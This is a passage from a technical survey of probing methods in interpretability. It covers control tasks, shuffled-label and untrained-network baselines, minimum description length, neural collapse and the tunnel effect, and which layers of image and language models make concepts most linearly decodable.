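
The raw input often accounts for most of a probe's score. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used probes to sort descriptions into ten emotions. The best probe, at layer 11, was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for chance. But a probe on the initial token embeddings reached 54.5%, and a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 54.6%. That leaves about nine points that can be attributed to the network's layers.

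The embedding layer is not always a meaningful baseline. If the probe reads the last token and every prompt ends in the same token, the embeddings at that position are identical, so the probe must score at chance. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which probed video-language models for whether a video had so far shown enough evidence to answer a question, reports exactly 0.500 at the embedding layer for this reason. This score is a useful check on the code, but it does not show how well the input alone predicts the label. A better baseline for that is a probe trained on the average of the prompt's embeddings or on its word counts.

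In the same study, the obvious shortcut was elapsed time, since the evidence is more likely to have appeared later in the video. The researchers therefore compared the probes with elapsed time and with the fraction of the video played. They also fitted a probe to brightness, contrast and motion. This pixel baseline scored between 0.58 and 0.66, and the weakest result from a model still beat its own baseline by 0.16. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used sequences of three to five characters from the text as a similar baseline. Its third comparison was a random projection of each activation down to 64 numbers. The projection keeps part of the real signal, so a high score from it does not count against the probe.

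Surface baselines matter most when the two classes come from different sources. *Excess Separability* (2026) compares a model's activations on two sets of questions to look for signs that a test set leaked into the model's training data. Any difference in style between the sets would also let a probe separate them. The method therefore requires both a task with randomised labels and the strongest classifier a researcher can build from the surface differences.

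Shuffled labels are easy to confuse with a control task. When labels are permuted across individual examples, a probe can't learn anything from them that applies to new data, so its held-out score should be at chance even if it memorises well. A control task gives each word type a fixed random tag, so "table" has the same tag in the training and held-out data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, but omits that the labels must be tied to word types.

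Shuffling labels is still useful because it measures chance performance instead of assuming it. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), small networks tracked a changing state along a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Labels within one sequence depend on each other, so the researchers swapped whole label sequences between inputs. On a bracket-matching task, the shuffled probes averaged between 0.2415 and 0.2432, while real probes reached 1.000. Guessing from position alone would give 0.2423. The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 shuffles, as *Learning to Read Out* notes, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. That is too weak for a researcher who picked the best of 36 layers, unless each shuffle repeats the whole search and the real best score is compared with the best score from each shuffle.

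For regressions, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, replaced selectivity with

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

where the control task permutes the target values and the control error is an average over ten permutations. They predicted the coordinates of cities from the activations for the cities' names. With a linear probe the reduction was 0.364 for GPT-2 and 0.555 for the larger BERT. Both clearly beat the permuted targets. But Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, reached 0.498. It had trained on far more text than BERT, so the comparison is not a clean one, but it suggests that GPT-2's activations made geography no easier to read than a good set of word vectors would.

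### Untrained networks

The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that random weights do not erase the input. A probe can use whatever information is easy to read from an untrained network's activations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions. The paper reproduces the effect with a fully randomised BERT. A simple probe on the random network's activations predicted sentiment from 300 film-review sentences with better than trivial accuracy.

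*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) provides a stronger example. They probed a network that designs molecules and found many chemical properties easy to decode. Probes on a randomly initialised network of the same architecture did essentially as well on every property, and scored within 0.005 of the trained network's probes on drug-likeness. They concluded that the probes were reading the molecular graph and the way the network encodes atoms, not anything it had learned. A shuffled-label control could not have revealed this, because the information was present in the activations.

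A probe's accuracy on a randomised network depends heavily on which weights the researcher randomises. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, and a linear probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy on part of speech, almost as high as a probe on ELMo's second layer. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reset every weight in GPT-2, including the embeddings, and their linear probe's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. The experiments differ in architecture and probe training, but the trained embeddings probably explain much of the gap. Researchers can keep the trained embeddings to isolate what the later layers learned, or reset every weight to isolate what training contributed as a whole.

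*The Dead Salmons* suggests further variants, such as resetting a single block or comparing with a partly trained checkpoint. It also suggests rotating the activations at random, but this would not change the score of an L2-penalised linear probe. Whichever version is used, a single random network gives only one baseline score, so it takes several random seeds to see how much the baseline varies.

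Training may have added something even when a probe is about as accurate on the untrained network. Accuracy on ELMo's second layer and on the untrained layer differed by only 0.3 points, but selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo's layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. The probe had much easier access to word identity in the untrained layer, so it probably reached the two similar scores in different ways.

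### Minimum description length

Hewitt and Liang had to adjust their probes by hand before accuracy differed clearly between the real and random tags. Voita and Titov (2020) instead changed how probes are scored in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, a sender has the activations and the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, but the receiver does not have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to transmit it.

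The simpler of their two methods, the online code, never sends the probe. Divide the examples into blocks B₁ to B_S. The sender transmits the first block without any probe, at log₂K bits per label for K possible labels. Both sides then fit the same probe to that block, the sender uses it to encode the next block, both refit on everything so far, and so on. The total is

L = |B₁| log₂K − Σₛ Σⱼ log₂ pₛ₋₁(yⱼ | hⱼ)

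where s runs from 2 to S, j runs over the examples in block s, and pₛ₋₁ is the probe fitted to all the earlier blocks. Each term is the loss on examples the probe has not yet used.

Suppose 1,600 comments, each labeled toxic or not, arrive in blocks of 100, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Encoding the labels in the first block takes 100 bits. At one layer, the probe's loss on the next four blocks is 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 bits per label, and at another it is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Both layers end at the same loss, so they would tie in a conventional comparison. The total code lengths are 720 and 910 bits, because the probe at the first layer needed fewer examples to reach that loss.

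Their other method, the variational code, includes the cost of the probe explicitly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[ Σⱼ log₂ p(yⱼ | hⱼ) ]

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights that the sender and receiver agree on in advance, and β is the distribution learned in training. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how much β differs from α. The second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights are drawn from β.

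Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the kind that memorises easily. These are the results with the online code, in kilobits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. For real tags, description length ranks ELMo's first layer above its second, as accuracy does, whereas selectivity ranks the second higher. Description length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. The second layer was more accurate than the first with one seed (97.48 against 97.38) and less accurate with another (97.31 against 97.48), while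 the two layers' description lengths stayed well apart across five seeds.

The method also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's embeddings with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy at the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The code was equally long at both random layers, so the difference between the trained layers must come from training. The online and variational codes sometimes gave opposite results. For coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code at the second layer was longer for the trained network than for the random one, 56.8 kilobits against 54.3, but the online code was shorter for the trained network, 55 kilobits against 65.

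Description length still depends on the researcher's choices. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that the variational code depends on the prior α, and that a researcher could pick a prior to favour almost any probe. The online code needs no explicit prior, but the penalty and fitting procedure affect its length in a similar way, especially on the small early blocks. The total also grows with the dataset, so code lengths are comparable only for the same labels in the same order. With those fixed, the online code suits a layer sweep well because it only requires refitting an ordinary probe about ten times.

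### Do control tasks measure the probe?

Li and colleagues found a case in which selectivity and the untrained baseline contradict each other. Instead of fitting a classifier to GPT-2's activations, they trained a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the sentence, so that GPT-2 itself would output the label. They compared this with two ordinary probes on part of speech, in per cent:

| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained GPT-2, real tags |
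|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

Prompting ranks worst of the three methods by selectivity but best by the untrained baseline. On an untrained network, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), so it seems to learn very little by itself. The two ordinary probes rank in the same order on both tests.

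To explain the conflict, they also ran the control task on the untrained GPT-2. Accuracy on the random tags fell to 7.7% for prompting, 45.7% for the probe with hidden layers and 35.8% for the linear probe. Control accuracy therefore depends not only on the probe but also on how easily the network's activations reveal the word. Results from ELMo had already suggested this, since the same linear probe scored six points lower on the control task at the second layer than at the first.

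The untrained baseline can also mislead. A prefix works through the network's own layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that random layers may be unable to use it. A prefix that fails in an untrained network may still be able to learn a lot by itself in a trained one. For a layer sweep, where the probe stays the same, their finding affects how to interpret the control score more than whether to compute it. The score shows how easily this probe can identify the input at each layer.

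Pimentel and colleagues object on more basic grounds. They equate probing with estimating mutual information, so they see no difference between a probe that learned the task and a network that encoded it. They also question why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since memorising words is part of knowing a language. They find the control task artificial because it removes all ambiguity, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb. A lookup table with no learned weights solves the task perfectly for every word in the training data.

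Pimentel and colleagues also disagree with Hewitt and Liang about what probes' errors show. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their hidden-layer probe often mislabelled names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural, while their linear probe rarely did. They suspected that the hidden-layer probe was combining cues the network had kept separate. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this probe is more accurate overall, so it misrepresents the network less often.

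Their alternative keeps the real labels and degrades the representation. A control function c replaces each activation R with a vector for the word alone, and the gain is

G = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

the extra uncertainty about the tag T when only the word is available. With fastText word vectors as the control, English BERT activations left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about part of speech and the word vectors 0.39, out of 3.61 bits to begin with. BERT came out ahead in only five of eleven languages. The six negative gains are impossible as statements about mutual information, because by their own assumption the activation identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues blame the limited training data. But then even their large, carefully tuned probes were measuring how much a probe could extract from the data at hand, which is closer to usable information than to mutual information. They concede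 that probing should aim at ease of extraction.

The objection counts against choosing probes for high selectivity alone, but it doesn't weaken the case for controls. The gain is itself a form of raw-input baseline. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways of controlling a probe, which makes the choice between them largely practical.

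*Pareto Probing*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, proposes plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity as a compromise. Complexity can be measured, for instance, by how well the probe fits shuffled training labels. The paper found that judging representations only by what very simple probes can extract ranks one-hot vectors (lists of zeros with a single one marking the word) above BERT on part of speech. If accuracy is the only criterion, it argues, probing becomes ordinary engineering. The paper also recommends harder tasks, such as full dependency parsing, where BERT-like models were far ahead of word vectors.

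The dispute may matter less than it seems for choosing a layer. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) mentions several studies in which complex probes scored higher but showed similar relative trends, though it calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal. Researchers still use control tasks. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) applied the word-type version to sparse autoencoders, and Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines first among their standards for probing studies.

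### Designing a control for a new concept

Assigning random labels to words makes little sense when the concept belongs to a whole sentence or reasoning step. The researcher instead has to look for another property of the examples that appears in both the training and test data and could predict the label.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two language models answer questions from 25 tasks, once directly and once with written reasoning. They copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into the direct run and checked whether the model now answered correctly. They labelled the activation "recovering" if it did and "failed" if it didn't. They then tested whether a linear probe could predict this label from the activation alone, on questions it had not been trained on.

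The likely shortcut was a token's position in the reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position, without using any information about the solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas designed two controls for this shortcut.

The origin control gives every activation at a given position the same random label. It is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words, and a probe can solve it only by recovering the position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions recover there, so a probe can beat chance only by using the suspected shortcut of predicting each position's success rate. *Learning to Read Out* applies the same idea by shuffling labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length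 and type.

The average AUROCs over the 25 tasks were:

| Model and layer | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes can partly recover position, but position predicts the real label only weakly. One failure is not visible in the averages. On a task about judging causes, Qwen's probe scored 0.524, which was 0.021 below the origin control and only 0.042 above the within-position control.

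How a control probe is fitted matters as much as its labels, so each one used the same split of questions and the same penalty as the real probe. The controls hardly affected the choice of layer. In LLaMA, layer 31 had a slightly higher AUROC than layer 29 (0.838 against 0.836) and lower selectivity against the origin control (0.218 against 0.221), but these differences are too small to matter.

Even with these controls, a probe could take another shortcut by recognising easy questions and predicting "recovering" for most of their tokens. Shuffling labels between questions breaks the link between difficulty and labels in the control but not in the real data, so this shortcut would increase the measured selectivity. Computing the AUROC separately for each question would remove the effect, because a property shared by all of a question's tokens cannot help to rank them.

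## Where are concepts most decodable in image networks?

In image classifiers, the classes the network was trained to predict are usually easiest to decode in layers near the output. Many other concepts are easiest to decode in earlier layers, especially when the probed images differ from the network's training images.

### Probes for the network's own classes

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50 for the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, the photographs it was trained on. The probe after the first of its 16 residual blocks was wrong on 94% of validation images, and the probe after the last was wrong on 31%. The error fell from each block to the next, except for a rise from 76% to 77% between the seventh and eighth. Later blocks have more channels, which gives their probes more inputs, but this cannot explain the whole improvement, because the error fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that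 all have 1,024 channels.

Inception v3 showed a similarly gradual improvement, although the comparison was rougher. To save memory, Alain and Bengio kept only 1,000 randomly chosen values from each layer. This was a quarter of the values at some layers and less than 1% at others, and they acknowledged that no choice was entirely fair.

Linear probes can become more accurate with depth even in an untrained network. In a small handwritten-digit network with random weights, probe error fell from 8% to 2% through the layers, with most of the drop at the first ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

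Alain and Bengio also used probes to show that half of a network's layers were idle, which they could not have detected from the loss alone. The network had 128 fully connected layers, normally too many to train, and a shortcut around the first half. It learned to classify digits, but after 2,000 batches the probes in the bypassed half found no useful signal.

In all these experiments, the probes predicted the same labels that the network was trained to predict. A linear classifier reads the last layer, so training directly rewards making those labels linearly decodable there. Alain and Bengio pointed out that researchers could also probe for other labels, but training gives no such reason for those scores to keep rising up to the last layer.

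### Why late layers lose other concepts

A classifier's last layers only have to preserve the information that separates the classes. The exact outline of a dog may help earlier layers recognise the dog, but it adds little after that.

*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) applied linear probes to a 12-layer vision transformer trained only to classify images. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. The probes predicted whether each patch contained an object boundary and how far away the surface shown in it was. Boundary predictions were scored by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.34 here for a random one. The score rose from 0.46 at the input to 0.82 at layer 3 and 0.83 at layer 5, then fell to 0.62 at layer 12. The same network with random weights scored about 0.60 at nearly every layer, so by layer 12 training had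 made almost no difference to how well a linear probe could detect boundaries.

Decoding of distance declined less in the late layers. The average error was 1.13 metres at the input, 0.88 in the middle layers and 0.99 at layer 12, compared with about 1.1 for random weights. Sanghavi places the best layer for distance at layer 8, two to three layers after the best layer for boundaries, and likens this order to the visual cortex. But the errors at layers 5 and 8 were identical to four decimal places. The experiment is therefore good evidence that both concepts become less decodable in late layers, but weak evidence that distance emerges after boundaries.

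One mechanism that could cause such a decline is neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained classifiers of three architectures on seven datasets, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In the last layer before the classifier, the activations for each class shrank towards a single point, their mean. The class means became equally long, measured from their common centre, and spread as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approached

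−1/(C − 1)

which for ten classes is an angle of about 96 degrees. The classifier's weights lined up with the class means, and its decisions came to match a simple rule: choose the class with the nearest mean.

If the collapse were complete in a network with ten classes, each class would have a single activation, shared by all its training photographs. A probe could still distinguish animals from vehicles perfectly, because a flat boundary can separate any group of these ten points from the rest. But no probe could detect whether a dog faces left or right. In practice, some variation within each class survives, but it is small, so an L2 penalty limits how much a probe can use it.

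Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images and found that accuracy on new images improved as collapse progressed. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse on training images does not necessarily carry over to test images. In several settings it describes, more collapse on training images coincided with worse results on test images and on new tasks.

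Collapse also occurs to varying degrees before the last layer. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) measured it at various layers of a 17-layer network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Probes on more collapsed layers were worse at classifying images from new datasets (a correlation of −0.60). Deeper layers differ in other ways too, so the correlation alone doesn't show that collapse was responsible. There is stronger evidence from adding a training term that keeps activations apart, which reduced the collapse and improved results on new datasets. However, more collapsed layers were better for detecting that an image belonged to none of the training classes (a correlation of 0.77).

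### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues argued in *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) that large image classifiers split into an extractor, which makes the classes linearly decodable, followed by a tunnel, which compresses the extractor's output and adds little accuracy. They placed the start of the tunnel at the layer where a probe for the training classes reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy.

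Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. In VGG-19, a plain convolutional network with 19 layers, the tunnel began at layer 7. In ResNet-34, it began at layer 20 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 29 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Inside VGG-19's tunnel, the number of directions in which the activations varied appreciably fell to roughly the number of classes, as neural collapse would predict.

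They then fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was usually highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell across the tunnel layers. So probe accuracy for the training classes can stay flat over layers where other concepts are becoming much harder to decode. Resetting the tunnel layers' weights to their starting values badly damaged the network's performance, so the network still depended on those layers.

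Masarczyk and colleagues expected the effect in most modern architectures, but their images were only 32 pixels wide. Harun, Lee and colleagues tested the claim with 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024). For each of eight new datasets, they compared probe accuracy at the last layer before the classifier with probe accuracy at the best layer. Averaged across the datasets, 39 of the networks lost more than a fifth of their best accuracy by that last layer, and only four lost less than about a twentieth.

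Most of those 64 networks were trained for the experiment on relatively small datasets. Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks trained on the full 1,000 ImageNet classes. They found a weak tunnel in two versions of ResNet-50 and none in the other six. Alain and Bengio had seen errors on ImageNet's own classes keep falling through the last block of a ResNet-50, so the choice of concept and dataset can change how probe error varies with depth even within one architecture.

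Their results are also evidence against using probe accuracy on the training classes to locate the tunnel. In one 17-layer network, accuracy on those classes reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, but accuracy on the new datasets fell from layer 9 onward.

### The same concept in unfamiliar images

A late layer can also be a poor choice for a concept that the network did learn, if the new images differ from the training images. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) studied this with frozen networks and nine datasets. In Waterbirds, one of the nine, most training photographs show waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. The test therefore uses worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles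 worst, such as waterbirds on land. CelebA and MultiCelebA, two sets of celebrity portraits, have similar imbalances.

These are the worst-group accuracies, in per cent, of probes on ResNets, fitted only to the original, unbalanced training data:

| Dataset | Last layer before the classifier | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 |

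Uselis and Oh call this setting "zero-shot", meaning that the probes were trained on no examples from the new distribution. But they used examples from that distribution to choose the best layer, so a researcher who has none might not get the same gains.

On Waterbirds, fitting the probes to data from the new distribution almost eliminated the earlier layer's advantage. Layer 7 then reached 94.0% and layer 8 reached 93.9%, compared with 86.7% and 79.4% when the probes were fitted to the original data. The type of bird was therefore about equally decodable at both layers, but probes fitted to the original, unbalanced photographs found a direction that worked better at layer 7 when the background changed. On MultiCelebA, the best earlier layer remained 6.3 points ahead even when the probes were fitted to new data.

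The gains were much smaller elsewhere. With vision transformers and probes fitted to the new data, the best earlier layer was ahead by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two datasets and behind by 0.2 on a third. On four stylised or difficult variants of ImageNet, the average gain was 0.3 to 2 points.

In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (March 2026), Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues asked whether such shifts explain the late decline in vision transformers. They probed every layer of a transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They used 11 datasets, including flowers, pets, sketches and CIFAR-10 images with added blur or noise. For comparison, they fine-tuned the network on each dataset, training all its weights further, and probed it again.

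After fine-tuning, the last layers were best on every dataset. In the original network, the last layers did well on flowers but declined on datasets farther from the pretraining images, most steeply on images with heavy noise. Odonnat and colleagues conclude that distribution shift is the main cause.

Fine-tuning alone cannot establish this, because it changes both the labels the network learns and the images it sees. The comparison between clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 is more convincing, since both have the same ten classes. Each probe was also fitted to images with the same corruption as its test images, so the decline can't be explained by probes trained on clean images failing on corrupted ones, as it could be in the Waterbirds experiment. The ranking of datasets by shift is less reliable because it was based on accuracy after fine-tuning, which also depends on how hard the dataset is.

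The best module also depended on the shift. On images with speckle noise, the output of the non-linear step in the feedforward network reached 63.4% at its best layer, compared with 59.8% for the residual stream. On clean CIFAR-10, it reached 85.3%, compared with 92.1% for the residual stream. This module has four times as many dimensions as the residual stream, which may explain part of its advantage on noisy images.

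### What the network was trained to do

Oscar Skean and colleagues had earlier attributed the advantage of middle layers to autoregressive training, in which a network predicts an image or text piece by piece. Odonnat and colleagues object that the vision experiments behind this claim used ImageNet, which was part of the networks' training data. The training objective still matters because it determines what the last layers have to produce.

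| Training objective | What the network learns to do | Where researchers found other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Name the object in an image | Object boundaries peak in the middle |
| Contrastive | Match an image with its caption | Features for object detection and distance peak before the end, then drop sharply |
| Self-distillation | Match the output of another copy of the network that sees a different view | Features for reading text in images peak in the middle |
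| Masked reconstruction | Fill in hidden patches | Features for outlining objects and judging distance peak before the last layer |
| Generative prediction | Predict the next pixel or patch | Object classes peak in the middle |

*Perception Encoder* (2025), a paper from Meta, makes the broadest comparison, testing layers throughout three large networks: the paper's own contrastive network, the self-distilled DINOv2, and AIMv2, which learns partly by writing captions. Each network's last layers did well on tasks close to its training, but on other tasks performance began to decline at earlier layers. DINOv2's last layers, for example, were much less useful for reading text than its earlier ones. The contrastive network's middle layers came close to DINOv2 on detection and to AIMv2 on language tasks, but its last layers were far worse on some of these tasks.

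The sweep mostly used trained non-linear decoders, such as a full object detector, so it shows where information is usable rather than where it is linearly decodable. As the developers improved the training of a 24-layer version, its best layer gained almost 10 points on object detection, but its last layer stopped improving after the early changes. They suggest that the final six layers work as a decoder, turning general features into the single vector that the network compares with a caption.

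They also connected a language model with frozen weights to layer 41, 47 or 50 of their 50-layer image network, then fine-tuned the image network. Questions about text, charts and documents scored 65.5, 65.9 and 56.6, respectively. Captioning, which is measured on a different scale, scored 112.8, 115.7 and 116.7. Using layer 50 instead of layer 47 made text reading much worse but slightly improved captioning, the task closest to matching images with captions.

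For networks trained with masked reconstruction, *Growing to See* (2026) found that features for segmentation (outlining the objects in an image) were best around layers 16 to 18 in long training runs. The error in judging distance was lowest around layers 17 to 20 and rose in later layers. The training objective alone did not determine how scores changed across layers. In shorter runs of a 24-layer network, a version built by stacking on more layers during training nearly reached its final scores by layers 16 to 18, while a fixed-depth version kept improving substantially in later layers. Networks with similar scores at the last layer can therefore differ greatly in their middle layers.

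Generative networks gave some of the earliest evidence that concepts are most decodable in middle layers. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) traces the pattern from networks that learned to colour black-and-white photographs, through iGPT (2020), which predicted images pixel by pixel, to Toto (2025), a video model whose middle layers were best for classification, tracking and robotics. A likely reason is that the later layers have to turn a general description of the image back into the details of the next pixel or patch.

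However, autoregressive training does not always produce the largest gap. In the larger study that Odonnat and colleagues published in November 2026, probing the best layer and module instead of the final residual stream gained an average of 4.4 points for a supervised transformer, but only 1.8 for AIMv2, which is autoregressive. The networks also differ in training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

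### What predicts the best depth

The best first guide to choosing a layer is how the concept relates to the training objective. If the concept is close to what the network learned to output, and the images resemble its training images, the last layers are a good place to start. If the concept varies within the training classes, as boundaries and distance do, the middle layers are more promising. Earlier layers are also more promising when the images are unfamiliar. In the November study, the best layer moved earlier as the researchers corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely.

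For concepts outside the training task, the variety of the training data also matters. Harun and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their 64 networks to predict how much accuracy on new datasets the last layer would retain. Eight properties of the network and its training accounted for 62% of the variation, and the number of training classes mattered most. When they kept the training set at 10,000 images but divided it into 100 classes instead of 10, the tunnel became much weaker. Adding images per class had little effect. Training on randomly cropped and flipped images raised the average share of accuracy retained from 64% to 78%, and higher resolution also raised it. Whether the network was convolutional or a transformer made the least difference.

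This helps explain why results from small datasets can mislead. A researcher who studied only networks trained on CIFAR-10 would conclude that the last layers are nearly always a poor choice for new concepts, but large ImageNet networks might show almost no decline.

Relative depth is a less reliable guide when networks of different sizes are trained on the same simple task. Masarczyk and colleagues made a fully connected network deeper and found that the tunnel still began at about layer 4, so the extra layers only lengthened it. The best layer stayed in roughly the same place, but its relative depth fell. In a related result, Harun and colleagues found that their 11-layer convolutional network retained 89% of its best accuracy on new datasets, while the 17-layer version retained only 69%.

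None of these properties identifies the exact layer. Uselis and Oh probed Waterbirds and CelebA networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, under the same general kind of shift. Layer 7 of 8 was the better choice for Waterbirds, but on CelebA layer 5 already reached 80.6%, compared with 56.0% at layer 8.

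## Where are concepts most decodable in language models?

In language models, linear probes usually score highest in the middle or late-middle layers. The best layer depends on the concept, the dataset and the token the probe reads, and several layers often score about equally well.

Training makes an image classifier's classes easy to decode at its last layer, but a language model's last layer is trained for predicting tokens. A linear map turns each token's activation there into scores for every possible next token or, in models like BERT, for every token that could fill a masked position. A concept stays easy to decode in the last layers only to the extent that it helps with this prediction. For example, after "The capital of Japan is", the last layers have to favour "Tokyo", and information about whether the sentence comes from an encyclopedia or a school essay hardly helps.

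### Middle layers against the last layer

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several models on 32 tasks from a benchmark for text embeddings, which are vectors that represent a whole text. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are causal transformers, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. They also included BERT, an encoder in which every token draws on the whole text, and Mamba, a state-space model that replaces attention with a running summary updated at each token. The study also tested versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had converted to use context from both directions.

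In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

These figures don't estimate how much a linear probe would gain. Only ten of the 32 tasks are ordinary classification. Most of the others, such as clustering and judging sentence similarity, compare the embeddings directly, so a few large dimensions unrelated to meaning can distort the result. A linear probe can give those dimensions small weights. Comparing the best of many layers with a single fixed layer can also inflate the gain somewhat, which matters more for a gain of 2% than for one of 16%.

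### Does compression explain it?

Skean and colleagues attribute the advantage of middle layers to compression. They take the activations of all the tokens in a text and measure how evenly their squared lengths are spread over different directions. If direction i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total, the entropy is

−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is low when a few directions dominate. On their account, predicting the next token leads the middle layers of a causal transformer to discard local detail and keep what matters for the text as a whole. The three kinds of model gave different entropy curves:

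| Model | What a token's activation can draw on | Entropy across the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M (causal transformer) | Itself and earlier tokens | Deep dip in the middle |
| BERT-base (encoder) | The whole text | High throughout |
| Mamba-370M (state-space model) | Itself and a summary of earlier tokens | Flatter than Pythia's |

The entry for Mamba follows the main text, but one of the paper's captions groups Mamba with Pythia as a model whose middle layers change sharply. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had deeper dips.

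BERT is a problem for this explanation because its middle layers also outperform its last layer, even though it shows little compression. A dip in entropy is therefore not necessary for middle layers to do better.

The dip may also reveal little about most of the text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced it to the first token, whose activation in many models becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of the rest. They proved that the largest direction's share of the total is at least

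(M + αR) / (M + R)

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other activations line up with the first. Suppose a text has 100 other tokens with activations of length 1, and the first token's activation has length 1,000. The largest direction then accounts for at least 99.99% of the total, however varied the other 100 activations are.

To test this, they removed what the first feedforward network in Llama 3 8B adds to the first token. Entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. This also helps explain why Skean and colleagues saw the dip in the residual stream but much less of it in the outputs that the modules add to the stream. Once a module has added a huge value, the residual stream carries it through the following layers.

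A probe on any later token doesn't use the first token's activation, so a fall in this entropy is weak evidence about what the probe can decode. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still connect the entropy to decodability, because performance on embedding tasks peaks during the compressed phase, while generating text requires the full depth. But that phase spans about 20% to 85% of the network's depth, so many other changes in the middle layers could explain the peak.

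### Do different concepts peak at different depths?

The best-known early result is an ordering of grammatical concepts across BERT's layers. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) gave probes a weighted mix of the layers and also checked where adding another layer improved the score. Part of speech came first, followed by syntactic structure, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Older language software carried out these steps in the same order.

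The order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it. In a sports report about a player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probe first labelled "toronto" as a place. In later layers, once "toronto" was decodable as the target of "smoked", the probe labelled it as an organisation (the team).

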